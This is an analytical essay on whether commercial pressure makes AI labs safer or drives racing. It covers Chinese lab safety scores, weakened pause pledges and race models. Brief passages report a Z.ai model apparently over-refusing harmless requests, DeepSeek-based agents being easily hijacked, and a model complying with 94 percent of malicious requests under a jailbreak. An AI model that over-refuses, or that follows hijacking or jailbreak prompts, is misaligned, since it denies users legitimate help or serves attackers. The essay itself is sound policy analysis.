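A comparison within China is fairer because the three companies face the same national laws. DeepSeek and Alibaba are also both based in Hangzhou. Alibaba sells access to its Qwen models through its cloud business and runs a large online shopping business.

Z.ai is the more useful comparison because AI is its whole business. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in Beijing in 2019. It listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, the first major Chinese AI developer to do so, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and had doubled every year since 2022. Investors valued the company at $7 billion when it listed and about $65 billion by July, so they evidently expect far larger sales.

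DeepSeek may have earned more than Z.ai by the middle of 2026, when DeepSeek's annualized sales were at least $400 million. But Z.ai had to answer to public shareholders, while DeepSeek could have kept operating even if it had lost its customers.

The table compares the three companies on the index and on four sets of safety tests that the institute reported. Outsiders ran the tests, so the results don't depend on what each company chose to publish.

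| | DeepSeek | Z.ai | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall index score | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Published safety framework | None | None | None |
| HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| AIR-Bench (higher is better) | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| TrustLLM (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Center for AI Safety, five tests (lower is better) | 54.1 | 50.3 | 56.3 |

HELM Safety, from Stanford University, covers harms such as violence, fraud and discrimination. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that break laws or company policies. TrustLLM covers broader qualities, including truthfulness, fairness and privacy. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, tests for harmful behavior in games, dishonesty and overconfidence, among other things.

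The last row uses the Center for AI Safety's collection of six tests, but Alibaba's model has no result for one of them. The published averages of 60.2 for DeepSeek and 56.3 for Alibaba therefore cover different sets of tests. On the five tests that all three models took, DeepSeek did slightly better than Alibaba.

DeepSeek came last on three of the four sets, though only narrowly on TrustLLM. Its HELM average nearly matches Z.ai's, but the two lost marks for different reasons. DeepSeek's model was easier to push into harmful answers, scoring 0.68 on the relevant test against Z.ai's 0.80 and Alibaba's 0.99. Z.ai lost most of its marks on a test of whether a model can avoid harm while staying helpful, which suggests its model refuses too many harmless requests.

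The test results explain only part of DeepSeek's lower index score. Judging by the letter grades, about 0.17 of the 0.4-point gap comes from current harms, the domain that relies most on these tests. Most of the rest comes from safety frameworks and information sharing. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had all signed the same Chinese safety commitments, and none had published a framework. But reviewers raised the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba slightly because they had dedicated safety teams. Z.ai had described its team, which has at least ten technical staff, in the survey. DeepSeek may have a similar team that outsiders don't know about.

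On this evidence, DeepSeek was slightly less safe than its two commercial peers, Z.ai and Alibaba. With only three companies, DeepSeek would come last a third of the time by chance alone. The comparison shows no sign that the need to sell made Z.ai or Alibaba more careless than a lab without that need.

### Tests by the American government

In its first report on DeepSeek's models, in September 2025, CAISI found that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow a malicious outsider's instructions. When testers used a common way of getting around refusals, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

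In July 2026, CAISI reported on GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June, too late for the index. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. CAISI also judged that it was probably more resistant than other open-weight models to hijacking, in which an outsider takes control of an agent. None of the publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, and it withstood more rounds of automated attacks than the other open-weight models tested, though fewer than the closed American ones.

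In the appendix on its test methods, CAISI names only two "other open-weight models" that it compared with GLM-5.2 in the security and safeguard tests, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, the latter from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. The finding therefore ranks Z.ai above two Chinese rivals and does not compare it with any American open-weight models.

This makes it a poor test of whether sales improve safety. Moonshot also has outside investors and paying customers, so if those were enough to make a model hard to hijack, Moonshot's model should have matched Z.ai's. But the result does agree with the Center for AI Safety's test of how well agents resist misuse, where lower scores are better. DeepSeek V4 scored 90.9 and an earlier Z.ai model scored 75.8. Alibaba's model had no result on that test.

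The report's other findings on GLM-5.2 are mixed. The model refused most openly malicious cybersecurity requests, but never refused in ten tasks that involved developing working exploits. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones.

CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers without additional filters, as a user who had downloaded them might. It tested the American models with the extra protections in their public versions. The comparison is fair to someone deciding which model to download, but it understates how safe the Chinese companies' own online services may be. DeepSeek reported that R1 was much safer with a filter added.

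The agency also has a stake in the results. It belongs to the Department of Commerce, which promotes American technology and restricts the export of advanced chips to China. When the agency released the 2025 results, the Secretary of Commerce cited them as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. The department has also acted against an American company, ordering Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend its Fable 5 model on national security grounds. Still, the agency's unfavorable findings about Chinese models deserve some caution, and its favorable finding about Z.ai is more believable because it had little reason to favor that company.

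### How sales could make a lab safer

DeepSeek's poor results fit the possibility that selling makes a lab more careful. The most obvious reason it might is pressure from business customers. A bank that lets an AI agent read its email needs an agent that strangers can't hijack, and it can change suppliers if the one it has isn't secure.

That works only if customers want safety and can tell whether they are getting it. Mistral, which sells to businesses and to France's armed forces ministry, came last in the index. It says customers should choose their own controls. Musk's lab xAI sold a chatbot with fewer restrictions than its rivals' chatbots, and some people were happy to pay for it.

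Lawsuits give companies another reason to be careful. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths that they blame on chatbots, and a jury verdict against Meta over children's safety came to $375 million. It makes more sense to sue a company with large revenues than a small lab in another country. But selling products can also cause the kind of harm at issue in these cases, a risk that a lab without customers avoids. A product with hundreds of millions of users will reach vulnerable people, and one family alleges in its suit that OpenAI removed safeguards over time.

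Companies with customers also have reputations to protect, which may be why they were more willing to answer the survey. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that companies had shown little interest in taking part at first, and that the higher response "shows that they care". They may care mainly about how they look, but that would still be useful if it leads them to disclose information that outsiders can check.

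Sales can also pay for safety research. The Future of Life Institute counted publications on extreme risks from 2023 to May 2026 and found 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI. Meta had 9 and Alibaba 4. DeepSeek, Z.ai, xAI and Mistral had none. The difference between 46 and zero is hard to dismiss, even though a short note counts as much as a major discovery.

The money doesn't have to come from sales, though. Google DeepMind published 13 such works in 2023, more than any other company, after nine years of funding from Google. Its total fell to 9 in 2025, after it became more commercial and tightened its rules on publishing. Anthropic's rose from 7 to 20 over the same period, as its business grew. DeepSeek's founder could afford a safety research team long before he had outside investors. The interests of the people in charge seem to matter at least as much as the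 source of the money.

The domain grades suggest that pressure from customers does less for existential safety than for current harms. Anthropic got a B- for current harms but only a D+ for existential safety, which was the highest grade any company got in that domain. Customers have little reason to pay extra for protection against disasters that would hurt everyone. Existential safety may also be harder to achieve. DeepSeek's F suggests that not depending on customers doesn't solve the problem either.

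### The weakened pause pledges

The four highest-scoring companies, which all sell AI or use it in very profitable products, have weakened their pause pledges. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that sales make labs safer.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later version | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training or delay release if safety measures fall behind | February 2026: delay as needed under certain conditions, such as a clear lead | Risk depends on every developer, so acting alone could backfire |
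| OpenAI | 2023: release only models with a risk of "medium" or below after safeguards | April 2025: stop developing a model at the "Critical" level until safeguards are specified, but requirements may change | A rival may release a high-risk model without similar safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: put release or development on hold | 2025: a hold became optional, then disappeared | None recorded in the index |
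| Meta | 2025: stop development at critical risk, and do not release at high risk | April 2026: continue, with precautions | None recorded in the index |

The reviewers did not accept the reasons. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Another criticized all the developers for a rule that "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, accused companies of planning to release systems even when that is "demonstrably unsafe".

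Russell's charge seems stronger than the written policies support. Google DeepMind still requires an internal body to judge the remaining risk acceptable before a release. Anthropic's board and trustees must approve any decision to go ahead in which a comparison with rivals' risks played a major part. The four companies also received the four highest grades for their frameworks, because even their weakened promises go further than anything Mistral or DeepSeek has published. But the change removed the part of each promise that would have been hardest to keep.

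Anthropic and OpenAI both cited rivals as a reason, and neither cited lost revenue. This fits both the market-wide version of the profit explanation and a race for power or prestige. Admitting that a pause costs too much would embarrass a company, so the stated reasons can't rule out money as a motive. The timing doesn't settle the question either, because the four changes came within about 14 months of each other, at companies with very different sources of money, while competition was intense and models were getting closer to the levels of danger described in the pledges.

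In 2026 the companies became more willing to discuss a joint pause. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause. But the institute's staff pointed out that each offer depended on several companies in several countries stopping at the same time, on terms each could verify, and that nobody had offered to stop first.

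On 30 November, Anthropic, acting on its own, delayed its newest frontier model by six weeks to develop better protections against unauthorized hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei had already defended the company's record in October by pointing out that it had kept its Mythos model from general release for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

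Amodei announced the delay in an essay that also asked for laws to bind everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the danger from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it, including whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. According to the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's proposals include outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Mowshowitz found it frustrating that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

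Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence of care than a pledge, because a company that depends on sales loses some by waiting. It also weakens the claim that commercial labs can't stop without a joint agreement. But the delay was short, and Anthropic decides for itself when the protections are good enough.

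## Why labs race when they have no sales to defend

When Anthropic and OpenAI weakened their promises to pause, both cited rivals as a reason. A lab with nothing to sell also has rivals, and it may care about losing to them for reasons other than money. OpenAI's founders wanted to beat Google years before they had a product. The best-known mathematical model of an AI race leaves out revenue, so it shows how far rivalry alone could push a lab.

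### A race without revenue

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's ability *c* is random, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with *s* = 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

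A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the others. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum ability μ determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. Dropping every precaution gains a team only 1 point. If μ is 10, the teams usually differ so much in ability that this seldom changes who wins. If μ is 0.1, 1 point is always enough to change who wins.

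If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, all the teams face the same choice and settle on the same safety level *s*, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. We can find *s* by considering a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε.

- The cut raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/μ.
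- The team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss. Then *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = μ/(*ne*),

or *s* = 1 if μ/(*ne*) is more than 1. This matches the formula in the paper, and the risk of disaster is 1 − *s*. The table gives the risk for μ = 1, along with the results of the paper's formulas for teams that know more.

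| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any ability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The risk rises with the number of teams, the enmity between them and, more surprisingly, how much they know about the teams' abilities. Two mildly hostile teams take every precaution when they know nothing about these abilities, but not when they can see who is ahead. If all abilities are public, the leader's level of safety depends only on its lead over the second team. The leader takes full precautions when its lead is long, but drops most of them when the race is close.

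AI labs can test the models their rivals release, so they probably know more about each other than the teams in the first column do. Safe Superintelligence's secrecy might therefore make the race a little safer. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slow pace. The two results may be compatible, because secrecy could make a race safer when there is no agreement to slow down and still undermine such an agreement where one exists. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their level of safety once and can't make a deal, while labs that have agreed to hold back need to see whether the other side is doing so.

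### Money as one source of enmity

Armstrong and colleagues once call a good outcome "successful and profitable", but their model has no variable for income. Money could still matter through *e*, since a lab has more reason to mind a rival's success if it expects that success to wipe out its sales. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the model to study a promise by AI companies to share extremely large profits, which would make losing less bad.

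How much safer a race becomes without the profit motive depends on what else the labs care about and how many labs are racing. Suppose enmity is 0.9, of which 0.2 comes from money and 0.7 from everything else. With two labs and μ = 1, removing the profit motive cuts the risk of disaster from 44 to 29 percent. With five labs, it cuts the risk only from 78 to 71 percent, because five labs race hard even when they dislike each other less.

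The model gives every team the same enmity, but its reasoning also applies to two labs with different enmities. In this example, lab A sells its models and has an enmity of 1, while lab B is insulated from revenue pressure and has a lower enmity. Neither lab knows its own ability or the other's, and μ is again 1.

| B's enmity | A's safety | B's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
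| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 28% |
| 0 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 12% |

The middle row shows spillover. Two labs like B would take every precaution if they faced each other, but B drops about a fifth of them when it faces A. In the bottom row, B doesn't care who wins and keeps all its precautions, even though A wins two times out of three. So a commercial lab can pull an insulated lab into a race only if that lab already minds losing. A also becomes safer as B becomes less hostile, which suggests that insulating one lab could help even if its rivals still want profit.

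These numbers depend on a very simple model, and nobody can measure a real lab's enmity. Other models focus on the market. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share a fixed benefit from the AI market in proportion to their speed, and a team that skips precautions may be caught and get nothing. Without that market, teams would have one less reason to hurry, but they would also no longer risk losing customers for being careless.

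### Credit, power and distrust

The desire for credit for being first is the mildest source of enmity. Biologists who feared a rival rushed their protein models even though they had nothing to sell, and AI researchers want recognition too. Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale* argues that the researchers behind R1 won recognition that is hard to get inside a closed lab. But the desire for credit can hardly explain why OpenAI's founders wrote about a dictatorship, even if it may explain why researchers hurry a paper.

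The desire for power explains better than profit why labs with no sales would race. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes unsafe races between teams that hope for "wealth or power". It includes the possibility that a military or terrorist group deploys its system in a desperate attempt to overthrow its competitors. Such a group would have no customers and very high enmity (*e*).

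The stakes are higher still if AI speeds up AI research, because a small lead could then grow. According to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, an unofficial translation that Liang has not confirmed, he told investors that DeepSeek's models had to be useful to DeepSeek first and to everyone else second. He thought the fastest route to AGI was a model that helps build the next one. A lab that believes this has a reason to hurry even if it never sells anything. But Liang didn't sound hurried, so the belief evidently isn't enough by itself to make a lab hurry.

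Distrust can lead a lab to race on very little information, even against a launch that nobody is planning. *Book review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, recounts that OpenAI released ChatGPT hastily because of a false rumor that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. Five months later Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". Both labs had commercial interests by then, so the episode can't show what distrust does on its own.

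Being behind also seems to matter in itself. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. Those who fell behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. They weren't running labs, and a disaster in the game couldn't hurt anyone. Still, the result resembles the contrast between OpenAI, which was behind and anxious in 2016, and DeepMind, which was ahead and sounded calm.

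### Staff who want to work at the leading lab

Even if a founder is content to come second, the staff may not be. The Reuters profile *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, reposted by Fidelity, quotes Liang's view that "the solving of the world's hardest problems" attracts the best people. The hardest problems are usually at the frontier, so a lab that slows down gives its best researchers a reason to leave. If they join a rival, they bring much of what they know, which strengthens the rival and leaves the lab further behind.

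Even a lab with no sales can lose researchers to faster labs, but this pressure would disappear if every lab slowed down together. It should also be weaker at a lab whose staff joined because they wanted caution. Sutskever said that only one person left Safe Superintelligence for Meta, though his lab had shown no work publicly.

### Competition between states

Governments have their own reasons to want to lead in AI, and some labs share them. Musk cited China's plans in 2017, and Liang wanted China to stop being a follower. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes a belief in Washington that whoever builds AGI first will gain a lasting, perhaps permanent, advantage over other countries. Someone who believed that would want to race even if AI never made money.

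Graylin, who spent decades building technology businesses in China, doubts the belief. He sees no finish line in AI and puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two or three months. He also points out that the belief's loudest supporters are AI labs and their investors, who would gain from lighter regulation and more government money. If so, some of what looks like national rivalry is profit-seeking. But commercial interest would not by itself explain why generals and ministers accept the belief.

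The usual argument for racing treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that people overestimate the gains from racing, that hurrying raises the risk of disaster for the racer as well, and that when one country races, the other becomes more likely to race too.

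Graylin prefers the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each hunter will go for the stag if he trusts the other to come, so the bad outcome comes from distrust alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, trust isn't enough, because each side can gain by cheating. If Graylin is right, governments could race without any greed, but they could also stop more easily than the labs suppose.

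### The Manhattan Project after Germany

The American effort to build an atomic bomb is the clearest large example of a project rushed with no sales to defend. It cost about $2 billion, and the government was the only customer. The chemical company DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, agreed to a profit of one dollar.

The Manhattan Project's scientists had joined mainly because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. In late 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, that December, but almost everyone else stayed. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, testified in 1954 that they had never worked harder to speed up the project than in the months after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

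The project also took risks to meet a deadline. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted to test the bomb before President Truman met Stalin at Potsdam on 17 July. The weather affected where the fallout would land, and his chief meteorologist had preferred later days with better conditions. The test went ahead on 16 July after a night of storms. The Army did not warn people living downwind and told the newspapers that an ammunition store had exploded.

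Profit played no part in this, but it is less clear that this was a race, since nobody else was close to a bomb after 1944. The United States was still at war with Japan and planned to invade in November 1945, so each month of delay could cost many lives. The Soviet Union was a rival for postwar influence, and Rotblat remembered Groves saying in 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

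Rotblat later wrote that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying on the Manhattan Project was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others wanted to end the war with Japan or worried about their careers. A large project can evidently keep its speed after its original reason has gone, because the people in it find new ones. A lab that no longer needs to sell may therefore not slow down.

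### The argument from Marx

People who blame profit for the race can accept that Liang is curious and that OpenAI's founders were afraid. They still have a good argument that such feelings hardly matter, because commercial competition determines how much it costs to take part.

Karl Marx made the general argument in *Capital* (1867). Factory owners worked children for brutally long hours, and Marx argued that competition forced them to, whether they were kind or cruel, through what he called "external coercive laws". He mentioned 26 pottery firms, including Wedgwood, that petitioned in 1863 for a law to limit children's working hours because they said competition prevented them from doing it voluntarily. Amodei makes much the same request when he asks for laws that bind every AI company.

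Marx added that the minimum capital needed to run a normal business grows as an industry develops. Small firms then have to borrow, merge or move to less developed trades. In *Inhuman Power* (2019), the Marxist scholars Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff apply Marx's ideas to AI. They argue that a few giant companies dominate its development and that AI could become something like electricity, which every other business has to use.

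Applied to insulated labs, the argument has four steps.

1. Commercial labs expect large profits, so they can raise a great deal of money for chips and researchers.
2. Their spending raises the pay of researchers, the price of scarce chips and the size of a frontier training run.
3. An insulated lab on a fixed budget either falls behind or looks for more money.
4. Only investors and profitable companies have that much money, and they want a return.

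On this view, other people's profits protect a lab from revenue pressure only temporarily, and removing the profit motive from one lab changes nothing in the long run. This version of the market-wide explanation is better than one based on fashion or fame because it specifies what a lab has to pay and who sets the price.

### What keeping up costs

Two founders' estimates give a rough idea of how fast the cost of competing has risen. In 2017 Sutskever thought OpenAI needed machines worth up to $12 million to keep up over the next year. In 2026 Liang thought the machines to train a model as large as the biggest American one would cost more than the $7.4 billion he was raising. That is over 600 times as much, which means the cost roughly doubled every year for nine years. Both men were asking for money at the time, so they had a reason to give high estimates.

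A lab can train a good model for relatively little money if someone has already bought the computers. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run of V3, its 2024 model, at about $5.6 million. That figure assumes DeepSeek rented the chips by the hour, and it leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the large sum High-Flyer had already spent on machines.

American technology companies have committed more than $800 billion a year to AI infrastructure for 2025 to 2027, by Graylin's count. Most of that pays for serving customers as well as training models, so a lab insulated from revenue pressure doesn't have to match it, but it still has to buy from the same few chipmakers. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) argues that the winner will be whoever can afford to "keep the lights on", and that DeepMind has an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic because it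 has a rich parent company, Google.

Staff pay supports the argument better than chip prices, because the bidders are easier to identify. In *DeepSeek's Reported Door Opening for Outside Investors*, Liu (2026) reported an industry estimate that rivals were offering DeepSeek's researchers at least double their pay. Luo Fuli, who helped design DeepSeek's V2 model, had gone to the phone maker Xiaomi. Guo Daya, a key contributor to its R1 model, joined ByteDance for a reported $14 million a year, according to Tech Buzz China. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, asked his new investors not to hire his staff or back any companies those employees might start.

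DeepSeek's first reported target, in April 2026, was only $300 million. That would have bought very little computing at the frontier, but it would have put an outside price on employees' share options, which an insider told Liu was what the company wanted. The round eventually grew about 25-fold, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). So the fear of losing staff to commercial rivals may have started DeepSeek's search for investors, and the cost of matching a commercial rival's model, Anthropic's Mythos, may have made the round so big.

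The table sets out when four labs lost or loosened their insulation.

| Lab | Change | What came before it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2019, a company with capped returns | Compute estimates in June 2017 | Insulation lost, since investors expected a return |
| DeepMind | April 2023, merger with Google Brain | ChatGPT, in November 2022 | Insulation lost, though Google still paid |
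| DeepSeek | June and October 2026, outside investors | Staff departures, and Mythos in April 2026 | Insulation loosened, with the founder still in control |
| Safe Superintelligence | July 2026, Nvidia's investment | Its own view that its research was worth scaling | Insulation loosened, with still nothing to sell |

"Loosened" seems the right word for DeepSeek because of the terms on which it took outside money. The state's AI fund was the only outside investor to keep its voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. But the pressure has grown since. Yicai Global reported that the October funding round valued DeepSeek at about $92 billion, and that attention had turned to whether its commercial results could match that valuation.

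DeepMind's position has shifted further. A source told Reuters that Google expected Kavukcuoglu, who took over in August 2026, to make Gemini more product-oriented (*Google shakes AI leadership DeepMind chief shifts role*).

OpenAI took 21 months to go from its compute estimates to a new company. Google took less than five months to respond to ChatGPT, and DeepSeek closed its funding round about two months after Anthropic previewed Mythos. Three cases can't establish a trend, but this pattern is what we would expect if companies that delay now lose ground in the market sooner. The shorter gaps could also mean only that investors have become keener on AI.

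### Evidence that could count against it

The argument from Marx risks fitting any outcome, because its defenders can count a lab that takes investors as confirmation and say that a lab that refuses them hasn't given in yet. To be testable, the argument has to predict which labs will change and when.

The four cases fit this explanation unevenly. DeepSeek fits best, since rivals' salaries and a rival's model both came before its search for money. At OpenAI, Sutskever's estimate rose because of new training methods, which would have raised it even without a market. DeepMind didn't run short of money, and its merger with Brain fits the investor version of the profit explanation better. Safe Superintelligence cited its own progress rather than a rival's, and Dina quoted its co-founder Daniel Levy celebrating that "the computer just got bigger".

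Even Liang gave mixed evidence on whether DeepSeek needed more money. In The Low Down's transcript, he said that DeepSeek couldn't afford as much expert data labelling as the Americans, and that half of its core researchers were labelling data themselves. A few questions later, he said that labelling had little to do with capital, and that DeepSeek would expand at the same speed without more money because it had started late. If his later answer was right, more investment would not have given DeepSeek what it lacked most in labelling.

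A deeper problem is that Marx's mechanism relies on bankruptcy. A pottery firm that fell behind lost its customers and closed, but an insulated lab that falls behind still has its funder. The Allen Institute and the Swiss universities pay market prices for chips and face the same competition for staff, yet they have not tried to match Anthropic's spending. Competition forces a lab to keep up only if the lab insists on staying at the frontier. Profit doesn't explain why a lab without sales would insist on that, but the motives that count as enmity do.

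A Marxist could reply that the funder has competitors too. A trading fund that loses money can't support a lab, and an AI entrepreneur told Liu that Liang couldn't subsidize DeepSeek with High-Flyer's money forever. Liang contrasted DeepSeek with Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, which he said had no need to commercialize its work. Bell Labs could take its time inventing the transistor because AT&T had a monopoly. The reply is convincing about how long a lab can be insulated from commercial pressure, but less so about why DeepSeek wanted to reach AGI in the first place.

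The market-wide version also has trouble explaining the years from 2016 to 2018. DeepMind and OpenAI were both insulated from revenue pressure and faced the same market, so they should have felt much the same pressure to race. But only OpenAI's leaders sounded anxious, and OpenAI's being behind DeepMind explains this better than the market does.

A slump in AI investment would be a better test. Chips and researchers should become cheaper, and commercial labs should slow down. The argument from Marx implies that insulated labs would then slow down too and find it easier to stay independent. If Liang kept up the same pace using the reserves he raised in October, that would be evidence that something other than the market was driving him.

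### Costly technology without profit

The same pattern might appear in any field where equipment keeps getting more expensive, even if nobody is seeking profit. A small group starts with a patron of modest means, the next machine costs ten times as much, and the group has to accept a richer patron with its own conditions.

DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014 is a reasonable example. ChinaTalk, drawing on Mallaby's biography, describes how Google's Larry Page gave Hassabis a choice between spending his best years raising money and using Google's to start work immediately. Hardly anyone then sold the kind of AI that DeepMind wanted to build, so commercial rivals had little to do with the cost. Hassabis expected AGI to need more money than a start-up could easily raise.

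Particle physics is a better comparison because it has almost no commercial side. After the Second World War, accelerators became too expensive for any single European country, and in 1954 twelve governments founded CERN to share one laboratory. The United States stopped building a huge collider in Texas in 1993, after spending about $2 billion, and many American physicists went to work on CERN's machine. Physicists still competed to find particles first, but the number of serious competitors fell as costs rose.

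Even as the cost of a frontier AI model rose, people founded xAI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and many Chinese labs, and investors funded them because one success could be worth a fortune. Liang complained to investors that China had far too many companies building the same kind of model. He thought they expected high margins, and that some would stop when the margins disappeared, leaving three or four.

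Profit may intensify the race by drawing in more labs, whatever any one lab's motives. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from two hostile teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 80 percent, even if no team cares about money. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites related work by Bueno de Mesquita and others (2026), in which splitting an industry's resources among more labs shifts them towards speed. A lab without revenue pressure could therefore be racing only because it distrusts rivals that would not exist without the hope of profit.

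States can also end up running rival projects. The Soviet Union tested a nuclear weapon four years after the United States, and Britain, France and China had followed by 1964, all at enormous cost and with nothing to sell. By contrast, CERN's members were willing to share a particle accelerator because none of them feared what another might do with a new particle.
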